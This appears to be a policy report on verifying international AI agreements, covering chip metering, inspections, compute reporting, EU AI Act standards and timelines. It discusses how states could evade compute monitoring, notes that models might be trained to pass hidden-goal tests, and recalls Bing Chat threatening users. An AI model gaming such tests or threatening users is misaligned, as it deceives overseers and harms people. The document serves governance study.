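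The comparison is limited because a tachograph measures something simple and its owner has to drive it past roadside inspectors. The owner is also a company subject to European law, and has far fewer resources to attack the device than a government that controls its own data centres.

### Twenty years to trust a calculation

Probabilistic risk assessment needs no factory. Analysts list the ways an accident could start, work out which safety systems would have to fail for it to become serious, and combine the probabilities. Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and each of two emergency pumps fails once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, the accident happens with a frequency of

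0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million per year.

But if a single fault, such as a maintenance error, disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, the figure is about 11 times higher. The answer depends heavily on failure rates and shared causes of failure that people may not have measured yet.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full study of this kind in 1975. Outside reviewers praised its method but, according to an NRC history, called some calculations "indefensible" and complained that the summary's "soothing tones" did not reflect the uncertainty. In January 1979, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission disavowed the summary and told its staff to use the method cautiously. In March, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important sources of risk, and both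 played a part in the accident. The investigations that followed called for wider use of the method.

Early estimates of nuclear plant risk relied on immature models and scarce data, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. In 1988 the NRC asked plant owners to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and they responded with risk studies of their own plants. The NRC had no formal policy until 1995, when its *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* set out how the agency would use these methods across its work. According to a University of Idaho textbook, no American nuclear plant can now get an operating licence without a probabilistic risk assessment.

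The method matured only as fast as engineers could gather data and regulators came to trust it. Engineers learned how often pumps and valves fail by running plants for years, and more money could have sped that up only a little. Overstated confidence in the first study then made regulators wary of the method, although it was basically sound. The 13 years in the table run to the request to owners, and counting to the formal policy instead would give 20.

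### Five successes are a biased sample

The five technologies appear here because they resemble proposed AI mechanisms. Their intervals illustrate how delays arise, but averaging them would not produce a forecast. All five were eventually adopted, so the sample leaves out devices that failed, such as an interlock that stopped a car from starting until its occupants had fastened their seat belts. Ford preferred the interlock, and regulators accepted it as an alternative to the airbag, but drivers hated it and it did not last.

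Because this selection includes only successes, it also leaves out devices whose science never worked. Engineering, politics, data collection and old equipment delayed these five technologies, but none was held up for decades by the lack of a basic scientific discovery. The five cases are therefore least useful for estimating how long it takes to develop mechanisms that still lack a sound scientific basis, such as tests for hidden goals in an AI model.

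The totals also depend on the starting point. Counting from Hetrick's patent adds 18 years to the total for airbags, and counting from the Grand Canyon accident adds 26 years to the total for collision avoidance. The difference between new and existing equipment depends less on the starting point. The rule for catalytic converters covered only new vehicles, and coverage took about 15 more years, whereas airlines had to refit their existing aircraft by a single date.

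Studies of energy technologies have larger samples. Bento and Wilson (2016) examined 16 technologies and found that the "formative phase", the early period of experiments and first markets before widespread commercial use, lasted 22 years on average. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, Gross (2018) followed technologies from invention to widespread use and found that this took between 20 and almost 70 years. Researchers in this field define the stages of innovation in many different ways, so these two results are hard to compare. Energy technologies also usually have to compete on price, while a legal deadline can create a market for a safety device that few people would have chosen to buy.

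## How long will the AI technologies take?

No verification device has yet gone from first design to routine use in data centres, so every estimate for AI is a forecast. Published forecasts range from "almost immediately" to eight years. They differ partly because some cover the time to a tested prototype and others the time until most chips carry the mechanism.

### The published estimates

The most specific figure comes from Aarne, Fist and Withers in 2024, as reported by Ansari. They estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop mechanisms built into AI chips, and that these would need another 4 years to become widespread enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Ansari applies the estimate to chips that count their own operations, to cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and to hardware that enforces a limit. The estimate counts from when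 a chip company starts work. In April 2026 Ansari still placed on-chip counting in the "requires R&D" tier, so there is little sign that the wait has shortened since 2024.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares what states could verify in July 2025 with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. For rules on computing in data centres, the answer changes from "no" to "yes". It changes only from "no" to "maybe" for a system that detects and responds to emergencies in running computations, and from "very limited" to "limited" for rules on AI-enabled weapons. The forecast pessimistically assumes that developers can spread training over small sites at little cost, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty covers even secret military uses. But the five years start only when governments commit to the effort,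 which includes fitting verification hardware in data centres and setting up a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which MIRI first published in November 2024, found that the vast majority of the approaches it covered would need years of research first. It was more hopeful about two of them. Engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Limits on traffic between chips would need only minor changes to existing technology. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another and an outside connection wide enough for text but too narrow for training updates. (Reinforcement learning would weaken this method.)

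Proposals from late 2026 more often give an order of work than a number of years. Lui describes growing interest in checking inference first and training later, and warns against putting most of the money and political effort into inference alone. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would begin with a simpler step, audited reports of how much computing each company uses for AI research, safety research and serving customers.

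*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce such reports. The company would log every job with its chip-hours and details such as who ran it and on what data. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen think the basic version could not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to show that a company had cut its research computing from 60% to 20% of the total, but not to enforce a fixed cap, because 6% of a million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

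### Ten mechanisms compared

Times in the table with a source's name beside them are published estimates. The 3.5 to 6 years for metering in new chips is the 2024 estimate, adjusted to assume that the chips spread faster, as explained below. The other times are rough judgements that assume steady funding from now on. Readiness ratings follow Ansari's tiers where they apply and are otherwise judgements based on the published tests.

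| Mechanism | Readiness (TRL) | Next step | Estimated time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips | 7–9 | A legal right of entry | Almost immediate, given access (MIRI) | Access |
| Audited reports of compute use | Not rated | A first audited report | About 1 year | Chips missing from the logs |
| Location checks by ping | 4–6 | A field trial with a red team | 1–2 years for companies | Protection of the chips' keys |
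| Power and current sensors | 3–5 | A trial at a working data centre | 2–3 years | Fresh measurements for each type of chip |
| Re-execution of inference | 3–4 | Results from a full rack | 2–3 years for companies, about 5 between states | A cluster both sides trust |
| Re-execution of training | 2–4 | Repeating a large run on different hardware | 3–5 years | Rounding differences |
| Guarantee processor added to existing chips | 2–3 | A complete prototype | Under 2 years to design and test (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*), then 1–2 to install | Secure enclosures and installation |
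| Metering built into new chips | 2–3 | A chip company starts the design | 3.5–6 years | Design, fabrication and spread |
| Data centre that rival states both trust | 2–3 | Agreement on who builds it | Within about 5 years (*Verification for International AI Governance*) | Trust between states |
| Tests for hidden goals in a model | Not rated | A method that works on unfamiliar models | No sound estimate | Basic science |

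Most of this work can be done in parallel, so the development times should not be added together. An exception is re-execution between states, which can't be ready before the trusted cluster is.

### How fast new chips replace old ones

A mechanism built into new chips does nothing about those already installed. Catalytic converters took about 15 years to spread through American cars because drivers kept their old ones. AI chips should spread much faster, because the total is growing so quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total in use grows at the same rate, and every new chip has the mechanism from the day a mandate takes effect, the share of capacity without it after t years is

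share = 1 / 2.5^t.

| Years after the mandate | Total capacity | Share held by old chips | Capacity of old chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 1 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 16% | 1 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6% | 1 |

The 2024 estimate of 5.5–8 years includes four years for new chips to spread, which would leave old chips with less than 3% of computing capacity. That is stricter than many rules need. If 84% coverage is enough, the spread takes two years and the estimate falls to 3.5–6 years.

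The calculation is sensitive to both of its assumptions. If capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, old chips would still make up 44% of capacity after two years. If a tenth of new capacity came from factories outside the scheme, the share without the mechanism would be 24% after two years and would never fall below 10%. Ansari warns that the period when a few companies dominate chipmaking, and could therefore fit a mechanism to nearly every chip, is ending. Ansari estimates that this period may last about as long as the research will take.

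The last column of the table matters most for a fixed cap, because the old chips keep their capacity even as their share of the total falls. Epoch AI had counted about 20 million frontier chips. If all were as fast as an H100, 1% of them could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks, and they could still do so three years after a mandate. Even if a tenth of the old chips failed every year, 73% would still be working after three years. Lifland argues that a company could get around nearly any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors, and old chips would be an obvious choice.

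Old chips are less of a problem for a rule meant only to keep secret projects well behind the leaders, as long as the leaders keep adding new chips. But better algorithms make old chips more of a problem, since the same chips can train a stronger model each year.

If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, delaying a mandate by a year also leaves inspectors with 2.5 times as much unprotected capacity to find. This may be one reason why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists tracking existing chips among the jobs that must start early, along with protecting model weights from theft and developing guarantee processors, trusted data centres and chips that can only run models. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI notes that a determined state might still be able to train models on them. A chip designed to prevent training would take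 as long to design, fabricate and deploy widely as a built-in meter.

### Time that money cannot buy

Serial time is time that extra money or staff cannot remove, because one step must finish before the next begins. If S is the serial part of a project, P the part that more people or better tools can speed up, and k the speed-up, then

total time = S + P / k.

If a device takes five years to develop, and two of those years are serial work that can't be sped up, then doing the rest three times as fast reduces the total to three years. Doing the rest a hundred times as fast still leaves a total of just over two years.

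Much of the work of developing secure hardware has to happen in sequence. The factory makes a test batch of chips, a red team attacks it, and the designers fix the flaws the red team finds before the factory makes the next batch. If making a batch takes four months and attacking it takes two, three rounds take 18 months no matter how many engineers the company hires.

Spending more on chips can shorten some tests. To be 95% sure that a sensor raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 chip-days, a regulator needs about 30,000 chip-days without an alarm. That takes a month on 1,000 chips, or three days on 10,000. More money can't shorten a test in which an opponent needs to study one version before defeating the next, or one in which a seal has to survive five years of heat.

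Companies and governments can also add serial time. Amodo, which is building a pilot system for re-execution, says some tools can check several claims while others can check only one, so developers need companies and governments to say which claims matter most. Until they do, engineers may build the wrong device. The same reasoning supports Lui's warning about inference. If researchers wait for inference checks to work before starting on training checks, two periods of development that could have overlapped will happen one after the other.

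### What could speed the work up

Retrofits would save the most time because they cover old chips, so states wouldn't have to wait for a new generation. But crews would have to install them on site. Twenty million chips, at eight per server, would fill 2.5 million servers. If each crew could fit ten servers a day, a thousand crews would need about 250 working days, assuming that the devices were already made and that owners let the crews in. States could shorten this by starting with the largest sites, where a few visits cover many chips.

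Extra money should help a good deal at this stage, because the field is small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an early workshop of about 40 participants, initiated by the Future of Life Institute. By May 2026, a one-day workshop on the broader problem of producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems had drawn more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Amodo dates the field to a paper published in 2020, a month before GPT-3. More than six years later, Amodo's re-execution pilot covers one rack of servers. Progress has been slow more because few people were working on the problem than because it is hard.

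AI may provide much of the speed-up on the software side. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* describes how AI and the proof language Lean are automating formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that software meets its specification, which used to require specialists. Formal verification suits guarantee processors and network gateways because they run small programs with narrow jobs. A rival can also check a proof with its own software, so it can trust the code even if an American model wrote it. But a proof covers only what is in the specification, not whether the factory built the hardware correctly or how strong the enclosure is.

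The same AI systems will help attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses in 2026, which shows that a building block that seemed finished can need replacing. A device that depends on it would then go back to an earlier stage. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the ability to check AI is falling further behind what AI can do, and calls for public, standardised testing tools that include formal proofs. This gap could narrow quickly in work that is mainly software if laboratories put their best models on it, but factories, crews and treaty negotiations will not speed up nearly as much.

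### Research that both sides can trust

China might reasonably refuse to install even a perfect sensor developed by an American laboratory until Chinese engineers had taken it apart, repeated the tests and looked for hidden transmitters. If they started only when the device was finished, their review would delay its use. For example, if the American team needs two years, the Chinese review takes a year and finds a flaw, and a new design takes another year, the device is ready after four years. If the Chinese engineers had been involved from the start, they might have caught the flaw before the device was built.

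In a November 2026 paper on "mutually trusted R&D" between the United States and China, Shih and colleagues divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they consider complementary. Inspections seem to belong to the first category, cryptographic proofs to the second, and taps or chip features to the third. States can negotiate inspection rights without sharing any technology, and mathematicians in both countries can check a published proof independently. A device inside a rival's data centre needs the most cooperation, because each side has to trust its parts, the factory that made it and the people who install it.

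The two countries could start with work that reveals little. They might test taps and sensors on older chips that both already own, publish the designs, and let each side's red team attack them. That would leave out the newest chips, whose security features neither government would want the other to study. Members of a joint red team also learn how to cheat, so the participants would need to agree in advance which attacks to share and which to report only as "the device failed".

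Duplication can replace some of the trust. Cankaya proposes repeating the same computation on several trusted clusters of different makes, so that one compromised machine could not determine the result. Each country could build its own cluster and compare answers. This costs more and brings back the rounding problem, but it lets both sides start building before they agree on a common design. Scher notes that who carries out the checks affects how politically acceptable a mechanism is and how much it endangers secrets.

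Diplomacy has not reached that stage. After talks in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to keep discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Such a system needs a telephone line and agreed definitions, and each side decides what to report. It could still save time later if it gave technical staff from both countries a reason to meet. Shih and colleagues say that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research and testing, and that public authorities and industry will need to be involved.

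### How far AI will move in the meantime

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a set of harder tasks. The shortest development time in the 2024 estimate is 18 months. At METR's rate, task length would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. Over 3.5 years, it would grow by a factor of more than 3,000. That is not a forecast, because the tests would stop being informative long before then, but a verification device that enters service in 2030 will have to handle AI very different from the models its designers tested it on.

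Some mechanisms would stay useful for longer than others as AI improves. A correct count of operations stays correct however capable the model is, although lawmakers may have to keep lowering the limit. Whistleblower programmes and behavioural tests would both become less useful. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and that evaluators might catch up if an international agreement slowed progress.

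But a pause can last only so long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how long two rival countries could sustain one. In the model, cooperation holds while the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. If compute keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation lasts 18.9 months.

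Suppose a state secretly uses a fixed share of its chips to train a model that matches the frontier, and the training would take ten months if it started when a pause began. If the state's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the same training would take four months when started one year into the pause, and about seven weeks when started two years in. Inspectors who visit every three months would have at least three chances to catch a run started at the beginning of the pause, at least one chance if it started a year later, and possibly none if it started after two years.

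Gan's figure of 18.9 months comes from a single example and depends on its assumptions, but it is shorter than most of the development times in the table. Countries that relied on inspectors alone during a pause might therefore need better tools before those tools were ready. They could gain time by also freezing the number of chips, but the old chips would then keep their full share of capacity, and a mechanism built only into new chips would never spread.

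## Does regulation have to wait for the research?

When a rule depends on a measuring tool or test that is still years away, lawmakers can delay the rule, pass it anyway, or pass a simpler one and tighten it later. Each option has defenders, and the EU's experience with its AI Act offers some evidence about all three.

### The case for research first

Some people who want research to come before regulation mean research into whether AI is dangerous. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep to existing law until researchers know what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computers. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors would demand strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based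 AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements to argue against them.

A separate argument is that a rule nobody can check may do harm even if the danger is real. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when no independent party can repeat the check or the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. Their example of a rule that invites such claims is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires the people overseeing certain systems to be able to "correctly interpret" the output. The article sets no standard of accuracy or method of checking. A company could formally comply by showing which parts of the input seemed to influence the answer, even if that explanation was misleading.

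Seth and Sankarapu worry that weak evidence will then become the norm. Fast product launches, national competition and the convenience of simple tests all favour it, and once one law accepts it, lawmakers are likely to copy the standard in later laws. They present this as a reasonable expectation, not something they have proved. For the near term, they propose voluntary pilots instead of new mandates, with outside evaluators examining a model's internals.

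### The case for rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think that waiting for evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from ever appearing. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They think poor scientific understanding can justify delaying a substantive rule but is a reason to pass a process rule sooner.

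One of their examples is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other researchers could not learn from them. A duty to report incidents could have produced that evidence. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet, because an engineer's written warning can help plaintiffs win a lawsuit. If every developer had to document risks, and courts could compare one company's records with its competitors', staying silent would no longer be the safe choice.

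The paper lists 15 duties and institutions that governments could introduce immediately, including registration of large models, risk assessments, reports on computing resources and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation before. In 1965, a cancer doctor urged the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history shows that the argument can be misused, but not that any particular AI rule would work. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since Bommasani's group also supports a registry and incident reporting, though it doesn't say what part regulators should play.

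Process rules have a verification problem too, because a company can report a false figure for its computing as easily as it can exceed a limit. But once the law requires a figure, a false one is a specific lie that a whistleblower or an auditor can later expose.

Rules can also create a market for technology, which is how Petrie and colleagues hope to get guarantee processors built.

### The case for stages

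Regulation could begin with duties that a regulator can check now and add stricter ones as tools pass agreed tests. CSET's advice on chip location, Lifland's plan for audited compute reports and AVERI's graded audits all take this staged approach.

For this to be more than a promise, the law would have to state in advance the test for starting each later stage. It might require companies to report training compute from the first year, and to install power sensors once a sensor has caught 95% of a red team's hidden runs in a year-long trial, with few enough false alarms that inspectors could investigate them. Without such a test, the law could easily stay at its first stage. Even a stage with a set date can be dropped, as the audits once planned for SB 53 were.

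### What happened to Europe's high-risk rules

The EU passed its AI Act before most of the technical detail existed. The missing detail mainly affected "high-risk" systems, such as software that marks exams, sorts job applications or judges credit. The law sets general requirements for these systems, and harmonised standards turn the requirements into specifications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows an officially listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities have to prove it broke the law.

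The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The table draws mainly on the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the service updated in October 2026.

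| Date | Standards | Law |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for standards by April 2025 | |
| July 2024 | | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the deadline | |
| August 2025 | They miss a second deadline | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026 | |
| November 2025 | | The Commission proposes the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which would delay the high-risk rules |
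| July 2026 | They publish the first standard | The Omnibus takes effect |
| October 2026 | The first standard gains legal force | |

Eighteen months after the original deadline, one standard was in force and the rest were still in development. The finished standard, described in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers quality management, the procedures a company follows. The unfinished areas include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which require someone to measure how the system performs.

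Missing science was probably not the only obstacle. The emergency measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) included a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. That step would make little sense if finishing the drafts required a scientific discovery. The recitals of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list the slow creation of national authorities as a cause alongside late standards and guidance. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, had noted both delays in March.

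The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The next table shows what it changed.

| Start date | Rule | Did it wait for harmonised standards? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | No |
| August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | No |
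| August 2026 | Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and deepfakes need labels | No |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or images of child abuse | No |
| December 2, 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems that were on the market before August 2 | No |
| December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) | Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Yes |
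| August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | Yes |

Everything in the first five rows therefore applies in December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the nine banned practices, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports how enforcement widened in the summer.

The duties for general-purpose models are the best evidence that a rule does not have to wait for a standard. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. Their providers can instead use a voluntary code of practice, which gives practical guidance but no presumption of conformity. Such a code is probably easier to arrange for the few companies that build these models, supervised by one EU office, than for all the companies that sell high-risk systems, supervised by 27 countries.

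The high-risk rules give some support to the view that research must come first, because lawmakers had to postpone requirements that companies had no agreed way to meet. But the rules also support Casper and colleagues' position. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, had existed since 2023, but its goals did not match the law's, so the Commission had to request a new standard that there would have been little reason to write without the law.

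Postponing the rules by 16 months also lets more high-risk systems qualify for a lasting exemption, much as a late mandate for chips leaves more old chips in use. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules start, it can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they gain time without fixing what Raposo sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. Whether the extra time is enough depends on when the remaining standards are ready. The first gained legal force about 11 weeks after its announcement. If the others appear by the end of 2026 and take as long, they will have legal force by mid-March 2027, less than nine months before the first group of high-risk rules applies.

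The Commission originally wanted a trigger instead of fixed dates. According to GALA's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk rules would have started some time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available. This is close to the staged approach, and it would have kept the rules from applying before companies had the means to comply. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but in 2027 the rules could again be due to apply before those means exist. A trigger also needs a final date, because otherwise anyone who benefits from delay has a reason to slow down the standards.

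### Inspectors in place of instruments

Physical access could remove some of the need to wait for the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, argues that greater access can often substitute for immature technology. The first three rows of the table follow their proposals, and the last two extend the idea to model audits.

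| Missing technology | What access could replace it | What the visitors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that report where they are | Inspectors count the chips and install cameras | The site's exact position, size and layout |
| Sensors that recognise disguised training | Inspectors see the code for a limited time, so that they can label the readings correctly | Training methods |
| Chips that cannot join a large run | Inspectors check that links between small groups of chips are too slow for training | The wiring of the cluster, but no code |
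| Secure computers for testing a secret model | Auditors test it on the developer's premises | Some of what the model can do |
| A reliable test for hidden goals | None, because auditors would not know what to look for | Possibly a great deal, without an answer |

Inspectors are a realistic substitute under national law. The Omnibus, for example, sets out how the EU's AI Office may demand information and carry out on-site inspections for the AI systems it supervises.

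Occasional visits are not enough, however. If a forbidden training run takes a month and unannounced visits happen at random, an average of once every 90 days, the chance of at least one visit during the run is 28%. Visits averaging once a week would raise it to about 99%. Even then, a server rack looks much the same whether it is training a model or running one for users, so the inspectors would also need logs, code or interviews with staff.

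Each addition to the arrangement makes it harder for a rival state to accept. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even at short notice if governments have the political will and the monitored countries take part. That is plausible, but the main obstacle would then be governments' willingness rather than technology. Agreement would be easier to reach if only a few countries held most of the chips, because fewer governments would have to consent.

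### What checking gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states so often refuse access. As Daley summarises their argument, a state must see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. For instance, inspectors' records of the location and power supply of every large data centre could also be used to choose targets. The 1963 test-ban treaty avoided this problem by leaving out underground tests.

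The argument can be put as a condition. Let *a* be the amount of access that one state gives another. An agreement is possible only if

a_min ≤ a_max,

where a_min is the least access that gives the verifier enough confidence, and a_max is the most that the inspected state can allow before the exposure costs it more than the agreement is worth. If a_min is the larger of the two, both sides may sincerely want a limit and still be unable to agree on how to check it.

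Daley argues that better AI can make this worse. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but may still carry them out. A joint secretariat compares records of chip use with lists of chips, and asks for access if they don't match. AI that analyses the records well would catch more violations, which lowers a_min, but it would also uncover more of what the inspected state wanted to keep secret, which lowers a_max. If, on a scale of ten, a_min fell from 6 to 5 while a_max fell from 7 to 4, a_min would exceed a_max and an agreement would become impossible.

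If the states respond by sharing less, the verifier becomes less certain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. Daley gives reasons to expect this cycle but doesn't measure how strong it is. The classifiers that could identify which well-known network a chip was training are some small-scale evidence for the first part of the cycle.

Privacy-preserving methods are the main way to limit what a check reveals. If a guarantee processor or a trusted cluster releases only an agreed answer, such as "below the limit", an analyst has almost nothing else to study, however good their AI is. A state can then allow a closer check.

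So far, the evidence supports this reply better for companies than for rival states. Chip makers already sell confidential computing, and proofs that a particular model produced an answer are getting faster. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist an attack by a well-resourced state, and they call a data centre trusted by both rivals "a tall order". The gateway that would pass on only hashes has only been designed and simulated.

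Even a perfect device would leak information in two ways. First, a verifier could combine its answers. With 20 yes-or-no questions about the size of a run, each halving the range, the verifier would know the size to within one part in a million of that range. The parties can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance. Second, whoever installs the device learns where the site is. This is harder to stop, because cryptography can protect a model's weights and code but can't hide the location from the installers.

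### When a deadline can force the technology

Technology-forcing rules demand what nobody can yet do. The history of car regulation suggests that they tend to succeed when a regulator can measure the target, companies believe the deadline, and those companies have the skill and money to comply. The exhaust limits that led to the catalytic converter largely met all three conditions, but governments kept changing the deadline for the airbag rule, which weakened it. Two cases from one industry are weak evidence for a general law, but the conditions help to sort AI rules.

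| Rule | Can a regulator measure success? | Is the deadline credible? | Can firms comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content (EU) | Mostly, though editing may remove a mark | Yes, after four extra months for existing systems | Probably; more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code |
| Prevent sexual images of people without consent (EU) | Partly, because testers can show that a system fails | Yes | Mostly, but it is harder for models that users can download and alter |
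| Make high-risk systems accurate and robust (EU) | Not consistently until the standards exist | Less so since the postponement | Probably |
| Put a secure meter in every new AI chip | Yes, if the rule defines the attacks it must resist | No law sets one | Probably, within an estimated 18 months to 4 years |
| Show that a model has no hidden goals | No | No date would help | No |

The marking rule comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but it forces little new technology, because developers already know how to attach marks. The ban on sexual images puts more pressure on developers to improve their technology. If a system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, its provider must have reasonable safeguards. Under the recitals, these are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. The requirement therefore gets stricter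 as safeguards improve, without a new law.

A chip meter is a better candidate for a forcing rule. Only a few companies design the leading chips, and they have the money and engineers to try to build one. The Chip Security Act requires only what is already feasible. A stricter law would have to require more than an accurate count, or companies could comply with a counter that is easy to alter. It might require, for example, that a red team with $1 million and three months be unable to alter the reading without leaving a trace.

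A deadline for testing models for hidden goals could do harm, because developers would have to pass whatever test the regulator chose, and some would train their models to pass it. The regulator would then certify every model without knowing any better which ones were safe. The research-first camp is right in this case, although a government can still fund the research and require developers to give researchers the access they need.

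Deadlines are weaker between states, because no regulator can fine a government for missing one. Two rival states could still agree on a test before anyone builds the device, and promise to install the device once it passes. They would also have to agree on who judges the result, since a state that can reject every result can delay installation indefinitely.
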